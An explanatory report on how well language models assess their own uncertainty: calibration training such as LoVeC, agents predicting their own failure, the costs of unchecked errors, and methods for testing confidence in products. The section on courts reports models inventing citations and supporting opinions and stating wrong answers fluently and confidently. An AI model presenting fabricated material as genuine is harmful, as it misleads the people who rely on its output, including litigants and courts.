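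Scoring rules that reward abstention can also create odd incentives. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the firm's overall Intelligence Index, and the absence of hallucination, $1-H$, a 5% weight. If a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 9, it earns 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, it earns 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00. The extra right answer lowers the total because it leaves fewer declined questions to offset the 12 errors. The net score doesn't have this problem.

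Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that when the benchmark launched, even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the top score is 67, on a version that omits questions that had become easy for most models. Much of that gain comes from models answering more questions correctly, so it isn't a measure of better self-assessment.

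### Training a model to rate each sentence

A model can answer a short question, hedge or decline, but in a long text it has to express doubt in some sentences and not in others. Two projects from 2024 trained models to do this. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, to train models to include phrases such as "I believe" or a percentage. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues used pairs of better and worse replies to train models to flag uncertain claims as they wrote. A program can't easily extract a probability from such phrases, so both methods are hard to compare with others by score.

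Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, had models add a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence instead. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models. For a sentence with stated confidence $c$ and a fact-checker's score $f$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward depends on

$$f\ln c+(1-f)\ln(1-c)$$

This reward is highest when $c=f$. If a fact-checker scores a sentence 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 gives a reward of −0.61 and a confidence of 0.9 gives −0.76. The penalty grows steeply as confidence in a false sentence approaches 1. Rewards based on the plain or squared difference between $c$ and $f$ also worked, but less well.

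This part of the reward does not penalize a false sentence if the model gives it a low confidence score, so LoVeC trains a model to label its errors rather than avoid them. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained models' replies were about as long and as accurate as before.

The training data came from WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 subjects that people had asked chatbots about, of which about four-fifths went into training. The fact-checker, itself a language model, compared each sentence with web search results. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of training after a round of ordinary supervised training on correctly scored examples:

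- In GRPO, the model writes several scored replies to one prompt, a copy of the model checks them against the evidence, and training favours the replies with higher rewards.
- In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the model receives pairs of replies with the same sentences. One has the fact-checker's scores and the other has random wrong ones, and training favours the first.

They tested the result on new subjects from the same source and on two datasets they had kept out of training, one of biographies and the other PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. For a fair comparison, every method rated the same fixed texts. The table gives the results for Llama as a Brier score (lower is better), followed by a rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, which is 1 if both put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. LUQ is an earlier method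 that compares repeated samples.

| Method | Same source | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's stated confidence | 0.108, 0.09 | 0.209, 0.01 | 0.217, 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.145, 0.57 | 0.200, 0.64 | 0.167, 0.63 |
| Supervised training only | 0.091, 0.51 | 0.166, 0.56 | 0.180, 0.53 |
| GRPO | 0.057, 0.57 | 0.085, 0.65 | 0.113, 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.060, 0.60 | 0.090, 0.66 | 0.096, 0.63 |

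Before training, the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether its sentences were true. Supervised training produced most of the improvement in ranking true sentences above false ones. Reinforcement learning then improved ranking a little more and calibration a lot. On biographies, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.26 after supervised training to 0.04 after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The gains held on both datasets from outside the training source, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models also gave competitive confidence scores on short trivia questions.

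The trained models ranked sentences about as well as LUQ did, without drawing repeated samples, and the method ran about 20 times faster. Combining DPO's scores with LUQ's raised the correlation by about five points, so the two approaches capture somewhat different information. Training also worked without labels from a stronger model. When Llama checked its own training sentences against the evidence, DPO did slightly worse than with GPT-4o's labels but still beat LUQ.

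Training also changed how the model used the scale. For one false sentence, about a system called MiniGPT4, the GRPO-trained model's most probable score was 2, followed by 3, 4 and 5. After supervised training alone, the most probable score was 0, followed by 10. The supervised model had picked a suitable score without learning that 0 and 10 are opposite ends of the scale.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that training can improve a model's reports of uncertainty in long text. However, they tested two models of modest size on facts about named subjects, and left code, creative writing and high-stakes fields such as law and medicine to future work.

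### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state, after each action, how likely the whole task was to succeed. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, in text-based simulated worlds. The method has three steps:

1. The agent attempts each task six times and states a confidence from 0 to 100 with every action.
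2. Each attempt ends in success or failure, and that outcome becomes the label for all of its steps.
3. A step with confidence $c$ earns a calibration reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

If $p$ is the true chance of success given everything that has happened so far, the expected reward is

$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

The agent does best by stating $c=p$. The middle term reflects how uncertain the outcome remains given the record so far, and better reporting can't reduce it. Hathidara added smaller rewards for using the right format and for spreading out the confidence values.

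In ALFWorld, the main test environment, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, while task success stayed at about 20%. The drop in ECE probably overstates the gain in self-knowledge, because average confidence also fell, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, a smaller share than the task success rate because failed attempts go on longer. Hathidara concludes that much of the improvement came from learning this base rate.

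The Brier scores fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that said 5.7% at every step would score 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which describes a staged training method for long factual text, warns that both ECE and the Brier score can reward this kind of constant prediction.

Training also improved discrimination. Over the first three steps of a task, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An agent trained only to use the right format showed no clear gain on either measure, so the improvement came from the calibration reward. The exact form of that reward mattered little in a separate test on recorded runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where six different calibration rewards produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared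 with 0.56 for training without one.

Results from recorded runs need careful interpretation because the length of a run predicts much of its outcome. A simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted success in WebShop with an AUROC of 0.80. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a set of text games, it predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did. When Hathidara statistically removed the part of the confidence that these two quantities explain, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81 across the three environments, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

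Hathidara's most useful step was to separate an agent's ability to recognise which tasks are hard for it from its ability to recognise that a particular attempt is going badly. An overall AUROC mixes the two, so pooling attempts from many tasks can inflate the score of an agent that can only recognise which tasks are hard. Pooling claims from many texts can likewise inflate the score of a model that can't find the errors within one of them.

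In ALFWorld, training mostly improved the agent's ability to recognise hard tasks. At the first step, before any feedback, overall AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while AUROC among attempts at the same task stayed at chance. Over the first three steps, this within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after it. None of the four versions met the standard for improvement that Hathidara had set in advance. The untrained agent could already rank tasks well once it had seen some feedback, with a between-task AUROC of 0.83, so training mainly let it make that judgement at the first step.

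Failing to find attempt-level insight doesn't prove there was none. Only tasks with both successful and failed attempts count, and 7 to 13 of these allowed a direct comparison before and after training. There is also little to detect at the first step, since all six attempts begin from the same situation and differ only in the action just chosen.

The results in TextWorld were more encouraging. AUROC among attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but there was no gain over the whole run. The agent also won 26% of games, up from 15%.

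### A hidden signal or a lesson about hard topics

On an optimistic reading, models already have a signal of when they are unsure and only need to be rewarded for reporting it. LoVeC supports this reading because its confidence scores worked on subjects outside the training data. Training can't have taught the model whether each new sentence was true, so the scores must depend on something the model computes about the sentence or its subject. It also took supervised examples on only a few thousand subjects to turn stated confidence from nearly useless into a fair guide. Probes provide further support, since they find information about errors in models that have had no such training. In UNCLE, the comparison of short and long answers, training taught Llama-3-8B to flag far more of the facts it didn't know.

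But the model may be estimating familiarity rather than correctness. It could learn to give low scores to obscure companies and high ones to famous colleges, or low scores to exact dates and high ones to nationalities. Those habits would carry over to new datasets and produce a good correlation between scores and correctness across many subjects. They would also help a reader decide what to check, but they wouldn't help the model detect that one of two equally ordinary dates in the same biography is wrong.

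Zhang and colleagues found that LoVeC's score for a sentence depends on that sentence and not on the scores before it, so the model isn't just repeating one number for each subject. The finding doesn't show whether the model responds to the kind of claim or to the particular error. Hathidara's results in ALFWorld fit the idea that training teaches an agent what is hard for it, and the early gain in TextWorld is the main sign that it learns anything more specific.

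The case for blaming training is therefore strongest for failures to report uncertainty. Models whose stated confidence is useless by default can be trained to give useful estimates, and strong commercial models differ enormously in how readily they abstain. The evidence is thin for failures to notice particular errors. A direct test would pair a right and a wrong claim of the same kind from one text, such as two dates in a biography, and measure whether training makes the model more likely to give the wrong one the lower confidence score. If it does, better rewards could plausibly close more of the gap. If training only improves how well the scores distinguish between subjects, the model would still be a poor judge of which sentence in a familiar-looking report was wrong.

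## The case for caution in products where errors matter

A company that uses a model to draft contracts or summarise patient records can't wait for researchers to settle how well the model detects its own errors. It has to decide now which outputs a person will check. The argument for caution in such products has three premises:

- A model's self-assessment on constrained tasks doesn't show how well it will assess itself on open-ended ones.
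- In some products, an error that nobody notices costs far more than a needless check.
- Readers don't make up for a model's failure to warn them.

If all of these hold, the company shouldn't let an output through just because the model seems confident, unless somebody has measured how reliable that confidence is on the same kind of work. This applies even if the confidence is reliable, because nobody would know that without measuring it.

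### How far test results carry over

Qwen3.5-27B illustrates the premise about constrained tasks. Its final confidence predicted success well when it searched the web for a short, checkable answer, but no better than guessing in customer service. A company that had seen only the results from the search task would have badly misjudged the model's performance with customers.

Some signals do carry over to new subjects, including the probes for invented names and LoVeC's sentence scores. But both were trained on long text, and probes trained only on trivia did noticeably worse on long replies. The premise therefore applies best to a company that has results from trivia or multiple choice and wants to know about reports, and less to one that already has results from similar reports. It also doesn't imply that self-assessment will be worse on the new task. On command-line work, self-assessment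 was as good as on web research.

### The price of an unnoticed error

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. Its self-assessment flags 60 of the wrong outputs, along with 180 of the 900 good ones.

| | Wrong | Good | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| Unflagged | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5.3% |

These flags are useful. A flagged output is almost five times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. The flags have an AUROC of 0.70, which is higher than most coding agents achieve when they estimate their own success.

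Now let an error that gets through cost 100 and a check cost 5, and assume for the moment that a check finds every error. If a share $r$ of some group of outputs is wrong, an error costs $C$ and a check costs $k$, checking that group pays when

$$r>\frac{k}{C}$$

Here the threshold is 5/100, or 5%. The unflagged outputs have an error rate of 5.3%, just above the threshold, so even they need checking. With no checks, the 100 errors cost 100 each, or 10,000 in total. If the company checks only the flagged outputs, it pays 1,200 for checks and 4,000 for the errors it misses, or 5,200 in total. Checking everything costs 5,000.

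Slightly better flags would reverse the result. If they caught 63 of the errors instead of 60, with the same number of false alarms, the share of errors among unflagged outputs would fall to 4.9%, and the company could leave those outputs unchecked. If the flags matched the best probe for invented names, with 72% of errors caught and 10% false alarms, 28 errors would remain among 838 unflagged outputs, or 3.3%, and checking only the flagged outputs would cost 3,610.

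The cost of an error matters more than these small differences in quality. With the original flags and a check that costs 5, the cheapest policy is as follows.

| Cost of an error | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Check nothing |
| 20 to 95 | Check the flagged outputs |
| Above 95 | Check everything |

The boundaries are the cost of a check divided by the share of errors in each group (5/0.25 = 20 and 5/0.053 = 95). Self-assessment affects the decision only when an error costs between 20 and 95. If an error costs 1,000, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.5%, and the flags would have to catch 97 of the 100 errors before the company could safely skip checking the rest.

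Legal sanctions show how much unchecked errors can cost. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a US court that ordered an attorney to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel had spent on AI fabrications. The court also recommended that the Alabama State Bar find him incompetent to practise. If looking up a citation takes $50 of a lawyer's time, the check saves money on average whenever the chance of such a bill is above 1 in 1,100. Many penalties are much smaller, but even with a $5,000 penalty, the check saves money if the chance is above 1 in 100. Outside the courts, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government review because the review contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

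A company that counts only its own losses may check too little, because other people bear some of the losses. The $55,000 covered work that the other side should never have had to do. Judges also lose time, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports their complaints that invented citations distract from the merits of cases. Liability can shift some of these losses back to the company that supplies the model. In May 2026, according to Voss, a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI search summaries because it considered them Google's "own statement".

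### Small error rates in long documents

A low error rate per claim can still leave most long documents with an error somewhere. If each of $n$ claims is false with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a model writes a report with 40 claims, and each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the probability that the report contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

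Errors in real text aren't independent, however, because one false claim often leads to others, as it did in the biography of Rory Byrne. In 1,000 reports of 40 claims each, an error rate of 2% means that 800 of the 40,000 claims are false, but those errors can be spread across many reports or clustered in a few.

| How the 800 false claims fall | Reports with at least one |
|---|---|
| Never more than one to a report | 800 |
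| Independently of one another | about 554 |
| In runs of four, one run to a report | 200 |
| All in reports that are false throughout | 20 |

An error rate of 2% per claim is therefore compatible with anything from 2% to 80% of reports containing an error. When errors cluster, a report is more likely to have none, but a report that has any tends to have several. Missing the first error in a run is also more harmful, because more errors follow it and semantic entropy is less likely to flag them.

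Errors can also repeat across documents. If a model has learned a tax rule wrongly, it may make the same mistake in every report that depends on the rule. The mistake would then look like a well-supported fact to anyone who compared the reports.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best public record of model errors that a person failed to catch. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, lists these errors in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a count of 2,334 by 23 November.

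These are court decisions rather than filings. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, most often a fake citation. Filings are missing if nobody noticed their errors, or if a judge noticed them but didn't write about them.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for this conduct than for the original mistake. A model's own output is a poor check on its errors, because the model can invent a supporting document as easily as a citation.

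The record is less useful for estimating how often this happens. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered", and nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. They may lack the training to notice a strange citation, so the total is weaker evidence about how carefully professionals read.

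The number of cases also seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Meanwhile, more people are using AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing while fewer cases reach the database, each use is probably less likely to produce an invented citation than before.

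Some of the decline may be due to delays in adding cases to the database, though. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Government put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, so about 230 older cases seem to have been added later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

Fake citations are also the easiest kind of legal error to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks describes errors ranging from invented cases to arguments that subtly harm the client. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. It removed the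 quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

A program that looks up case names would pass that corrected brief. The best probes for invented names might pass it too, because they don't reliably detect false statements about real things. Giving a model access to documents doesn't remove the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better. But if models stop inventing cases and keep misdescribing real ones, the count in the database could fall faster than the harm does.

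### What readers do with a fluent wrong answer

A model's failure to indicate uncertainty would matter less if readers doubted its answers on their own. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether they do.

To make the advice wrong, the researchers asked about small visual details in films, which people seldom describe online. One of the six questions was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiments, named a Fiat 500. It got nearly all such questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

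In the first experiment, people in the AI group could ask the model each question live. About 10% of requests failed, so the researchers recorded three wrong answers to each question and from then on showed participants one of these at random. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Three of the experiments also paid some participants ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one, and gave nothing for "I don't know". The table gives shares of all questions, first without AI and then with it. The researchers didn't report accuracy for the first two experiments.

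| Experiment | "I don't know" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% → 6% | |
| Recorded answers on request | 44% → 3% | |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Same, with ratings and money | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Recorded answers, no ratings | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Same, with money | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
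| Same, with money | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

When no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments that measured accuracy. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

The design partly explains the fall in accuracy, since people who follow wrong advice will give wrong answers. But the AI group answered more questions and still got fewer right, so some people must have abandoned correct answers they would otherwise have given. The near-disappearance of "I don't know" is more informative. In the experiment with recorded answers and no ratings, wrong answers rose from 40% of all questions to 87%.

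Payments made participants in that same experiment more careful, but on average they still did worse than if they had declined every question and lost nothing. Participants without AI lost an average of about half a cent per question, and those with AI lost six cents.

These results support the premise about readers when a model is wrong and gives no warning. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where following a model's advice is often sensible. Participants had no particular reason to think this model was nearly always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with a model that is usually right. The experiments also didn't compare plain answers with answers that included a warning, so they don't show how much a well-placed "I'm not sure" would have helped.

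A better model doesn't always remove the problem. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often answered the other questions correctly but all got Monica's vehicle wrong. GPT-5.5 said that she rode a scooter, Gemini that she had no car of her own, and Claude that she drove a Toyota Auris. The conflict between these answers was good reason to doubt them, but someone who saw only one answer would have had no reason for doubt.

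A chatbot's tone can make readers even less wary. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people became less suspicious of a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar think that giving people ways to verify an answer may restore some of that suspicion.

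Practice doesn't reliably help either. MIT News describes a study of people who relied on AI to judge the accuracy of news. About a quarter of the participants felt they were improving while their performance declined, and a fifth gradually stopped relying on themselves and accepted what the AI told them.

However, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they trusted their own judgement too much. This is hard to reconcile with the film experiments, but the tasks differed. A fact-checker has a claim and some evidence to weigh, whereas someone who can't remember a car in a film has almost nothing to check the model's answer against. People who can form their own view may be less likely to be misled by a fluent error.

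Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This saves time when the confidence is justified, but it also means that overconfident errors get the least scrutiny. For example, a coding agent that gives a failed patch a high chance of success may discourage the review that would catch the fault. Showing users a confidence score can therefore do harm unless the score is reliable.

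### What caution costs

The simplest cautious product would withhold every flagged output. In the example with 1,000 outputs, this prevents 60 errors that would have cost 6,000 in total, but it also loses 180 good outputs. Withholding is worthwhile only if a good output is worth less than about 33, a third of the cost of an error. Above that, delivering all the flagged outputs would be better than withholding them, and checking them at a cost of 5 each would be better still.

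Refusals also harm people who have no alternative. Hicks notes that people who represent themselves often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. A model that declined every legal question would spare some of them a false citation, but it would leave others without help, including those whose questions it would have answered correctly.

Readers seem to lose less when a model hedges than when it refuses, because they still get the answer, but hedges become less useful as they become more common. Three out of four flags in the example fall on good outputs, and readers who discover this may start to ignore the flags. If a model marks all 40 claims in a report as uncertain, these marks don't help the reader choose which to check. Llama-3-8B hedged nearly all of its short answers when its prompt included ten hedged examples.

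Using probes to stop a model in mid-text also loses many correct answers. Losses this large aren't inevitable, though. On short factual questions, models that abstained whenever two of their answers disagreed withheld more wrong answers than right ones.

Checking by people also takes a lot of time, and it is less effective than the example assumes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that double-checking can use up the hours AI saves, which tempts busy workers to cut corners. Expertise isn't reliable protection either. Axios mentions a book about AI's effect on reality that contained invented or misattributed quotations, and an AI reporter who lost his job over quotations a model had made up.

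If a checker finds only a share $d$ of the errors, the condition for checking becomes

$$r>\frac{k}{d\,C}$$

With the original costs and flags, checking the unflagged outputs breaks even when the checker finds 95% of errors. Below that rate, the company should check only the flagged ones. If the checker finds 80%, the total cost, including missed errors, is 7,000 for checking everything and 6,400 for checking only the flagged outputs. A less reliable checker weakens the case for reading everything, but not the case for caution, because more errors reach the customer under either policy. The company therefore has a reason to look for checks that don't depend on a tired reader, such as a program that looks up every citation.

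A company should also compare the model with whatever it would replace, since people's drafts contain errors too. A total of 6,400 for 1,000 outputs is 6.4 per output, so the model is still worth using if it saves more than that over having people do the work.

These figures change with better models, and some models now rarely guess at short factual questions. If the same were true of long documents, far fewer errors would go unflagged, and many products could stop checking the passages a model didn't flag. A company would still need evidence from its own documents before relying on the flags, because declining to name a date is much easier than finding the weak sentence in a memo.

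This caution isn't worthwhile where errors do little harm. Someone who asks for thirty names for a café can reject a bad one in a second, so a warning on each would only slow things down. The same applies to a lawyer who asks a model for possible lines of argument and expects to discard most of them. An error matters more when one of those arguments goes into a brief with a citation, even if the lawyer is using the same model in the same window.

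## How to test and use a model's self-assessment in a product

To safely let some outputs through unchecked, a team needs to know how well the model's confidence separates good outputs from bad ones on the team's own task. The team can measure this with a few hundred labelled outputs and simple arithmetic. As a running example, suppose a company wants a model to write profiles of other firms for its analysts, and each profile contains about 25 factual claims.

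### Collecting and labelling real outputs

The team should draw test requests at random from those its analysts make, and run them through the same model, prompt and settings that the product will use. Staff who invent test requests tend to think of well-known firms, on which models make fewer errors. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, acknowledge a similar bias in their science and geography questions. They chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, so their results may not hold for obscure ones. Teams often don't notice a biased sample until after launch, when reviewers find more errors than they expected from the test.

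Somebody then has to split each profile into claims and label each claim right or wrong. Labelling whole sentences takes less work, but a sentence often contains several claims. In biographies by five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, Bouchard and colleagues found that 65% to 79% of claims were right, but only 35% to 53% of sentences were. Wrong claims were also easier to detect from the model's confidence than wrong sentences. Each model's best AUROC was 0.73 to 0.80 for claims and 0.65 to 0.72 for sentences.

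Every later step depends on accurate labels. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found so many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies that they labelled their own data. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false before running any experiments. The order matters because a labeller who has seen the model's confidence may be swayed by it. To test its labels, the team can have two people label the same hundred claims separately. If they often disagree, the instructions need revising before anyone labels the rest.

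### Getting confidence in more than one way

The team should measure the model's confidence in at least two ways, because different measures miss different errors. Asking the model to state its confidence takes little compute, but the answers are often limited to a few high values. Checking whether several samples agree won't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Bouchard and colleagues compared three ways of measuring agreement on a single claim. For each method, the table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the method's best version, and the number of extra model calls for a text with 25 claims.

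| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether ten further responses support the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Link claims and responses in a network and score each claim by its position | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Turn the claim into a question and compare six answers | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

The first method is the best default, because the network takes nearly three times as many calls and adds almost nothing. Five further responses work about as well as ten and reduce the extra calls to six. Stated confidence was worse than the first two methods but better than the third.

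The third method does badly because many small claims are hard to turn into good questions. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a natural question is what her profession was. But she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give different answers that are all correct. Farquhar and colleagues had more success with generated questions, partly because they split texts into larger pieces. The team can spot the problem by reading a few dozen of the questions.

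Combining measures can help if the team first puts them on a common scale. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, combined 19 measures for Llama-3-8B and 16 for GPT-4o-mini, using 100 labelled examples to adjust them. Scores ran from 0 for random ranking to 1 for perfect ranking. On trivia with GPT-4o-mini, a plain average of the rescaled measures scored 0.83, and the best single measure scored 0.77. On school mathematics with Llama, the same kind of average scored 0.62, better than the 0.44 from averaging raw scores but worse than the best single measure, at 0.72. A weighted sum fitted to the labelled examples scored 0.75. These tests used short answers, so the team would have to check that a combination also helps on its profiles.

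### Measuring discrimination within each output

Pooling claims from many profiles can inflate AUROC, so the team should also measure it within profiles, by comparing right and wrong claims only when they come from the same one. Let profile $j$ have $n_j^{+}$ right claims, $n_j^{-}$ wrong ones and an AUROC of $A_j$ among its own claims. The average, weighted by the number of pairs, is

$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_j n_j^{+}\,n_j^{-}\,A_j}{\sum_j n_j^{+}\,n_j^{-}}$$

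Suppose one profile has 20 right claims, 5 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.60, and another has 24 right, 1 wrong and an AUROC of 0.90. The first contributes 100 pairs of one right and one wrong claim, and the second contributes 24, so the average weighted by pairs is (60 + 21.6)/124 = 0.66. Profiles without errors contribute no pairs. If only 40 of 200 profiles contain an error, the estimate depends on those 40, and the team may need to label more profiles.

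If the overall AUROC is high but the within-profile AUROC is close to 0.5, highlighting doubtful sentences would mislead the analysts. The team can still use the confidence scores to decide which profiles a person should read. The average of a profile's claim scores is usually the best summary for this. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation with the share of true claims by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They note that the lowest score may still suit high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

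### Setting a threshold and checking it on new outputs

How many errors the threshold has to catch depends on how much harm errors do and how much work checks take. The team chooses a threshold that meets this target on one half of its labelled profiles, then tests it on the other half. It should split the data by profile, because splitting by claim would put claims from the same profile in both halves and make the threshold look better than it is.

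Bakman and colleagues tested what happens when the two sets of data differ. They used 500 examples from one dataset to set thresholds for catching a target share of wrong answers, then measured the actual share those thresholds caught on 1,000 trivia questions. The table shows the average gap between the target and actual shares, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Threshold set on the same trivia | On other factual questions | On school mathematics |
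|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Average token probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Most measures worked well when the threshold was set on the same kind of questions. When it was set on mathematics questions, P(True) missed the target by about 25 points on average, so a target of 80% could become 55%. This average doesn't distinguish between results above and below the target. If the result were above it, the team would run needless checks. Only four measures, including semantic entropy, had gaps below 10 points in every setting with both models.

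Stated confidence missed its target by 17 points even on the same trivia, probably because it takes so few values. If most answers get either 90% or 95%, raising the threshold from 90% to 91% flags all the 90% answers at once, and no threshold flags exactly the share the team wants. The team can check for this before launch by counting how often each value occurs.

The pattern was less consistent for GPT-4o-mini. For six of its 16 measures, the threshold set on the same trivia had the largest gap, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

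### Removing claims until a text is probably right

Instead of sending doubtful profiles to a person, the product could delete doubtful claims. Conformal factuality, the method that Mohri and Hashimoto introduced, chooses how many to delete so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a stated probability. It uses $n$ labelled texts and a permitted error rate $\alpha$:

1. Split each labelled text into claims and give each claim a confidence score.
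2. For each text, find the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Every claim above that score is right, so it is the text's safe threshold.
3. Sort the $n$ safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take number $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In every new text, delete the claims that don't score above this threshold, and have a model join up the rest.

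Suppose nine labelled profiles have safe thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and the company accepts an error in one profile in five. Then $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the product uses the eighth-lowest threshold and keeps only claims that score above 0.70. If a new profile comes from the same source as the nine, its safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being 0.70 or lower, in which case every claim the product keeps is right.

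The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a random one. A bad score doesn't make the remaining text less reliable, but it forces the product to delete more true claims. A score's practical value therefore depends on how much useful text the product can keep.

Mohri and Hashimoto deleted around half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies, which raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about a quarter to 80%. Deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points for answers to questions people had typed into Google, and deleting a tenth raised it by about as much for mathematics. The shortened biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, kept his newspaper work, books and teaching but omitted his birth date and award nominations.

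The guarantee has several limits:

- It applies to the average text, so profiles of obscure firms may contain errors more often than the stated rate.
- It can't promise an error rate below $1/(n+1)$. With 50 labelled texts, the strictest possible promise is about 98%, and a promise of 99% needs at least 99 texts.
- It assumes that the labels are right and that joining the claims back together doesn't change them.
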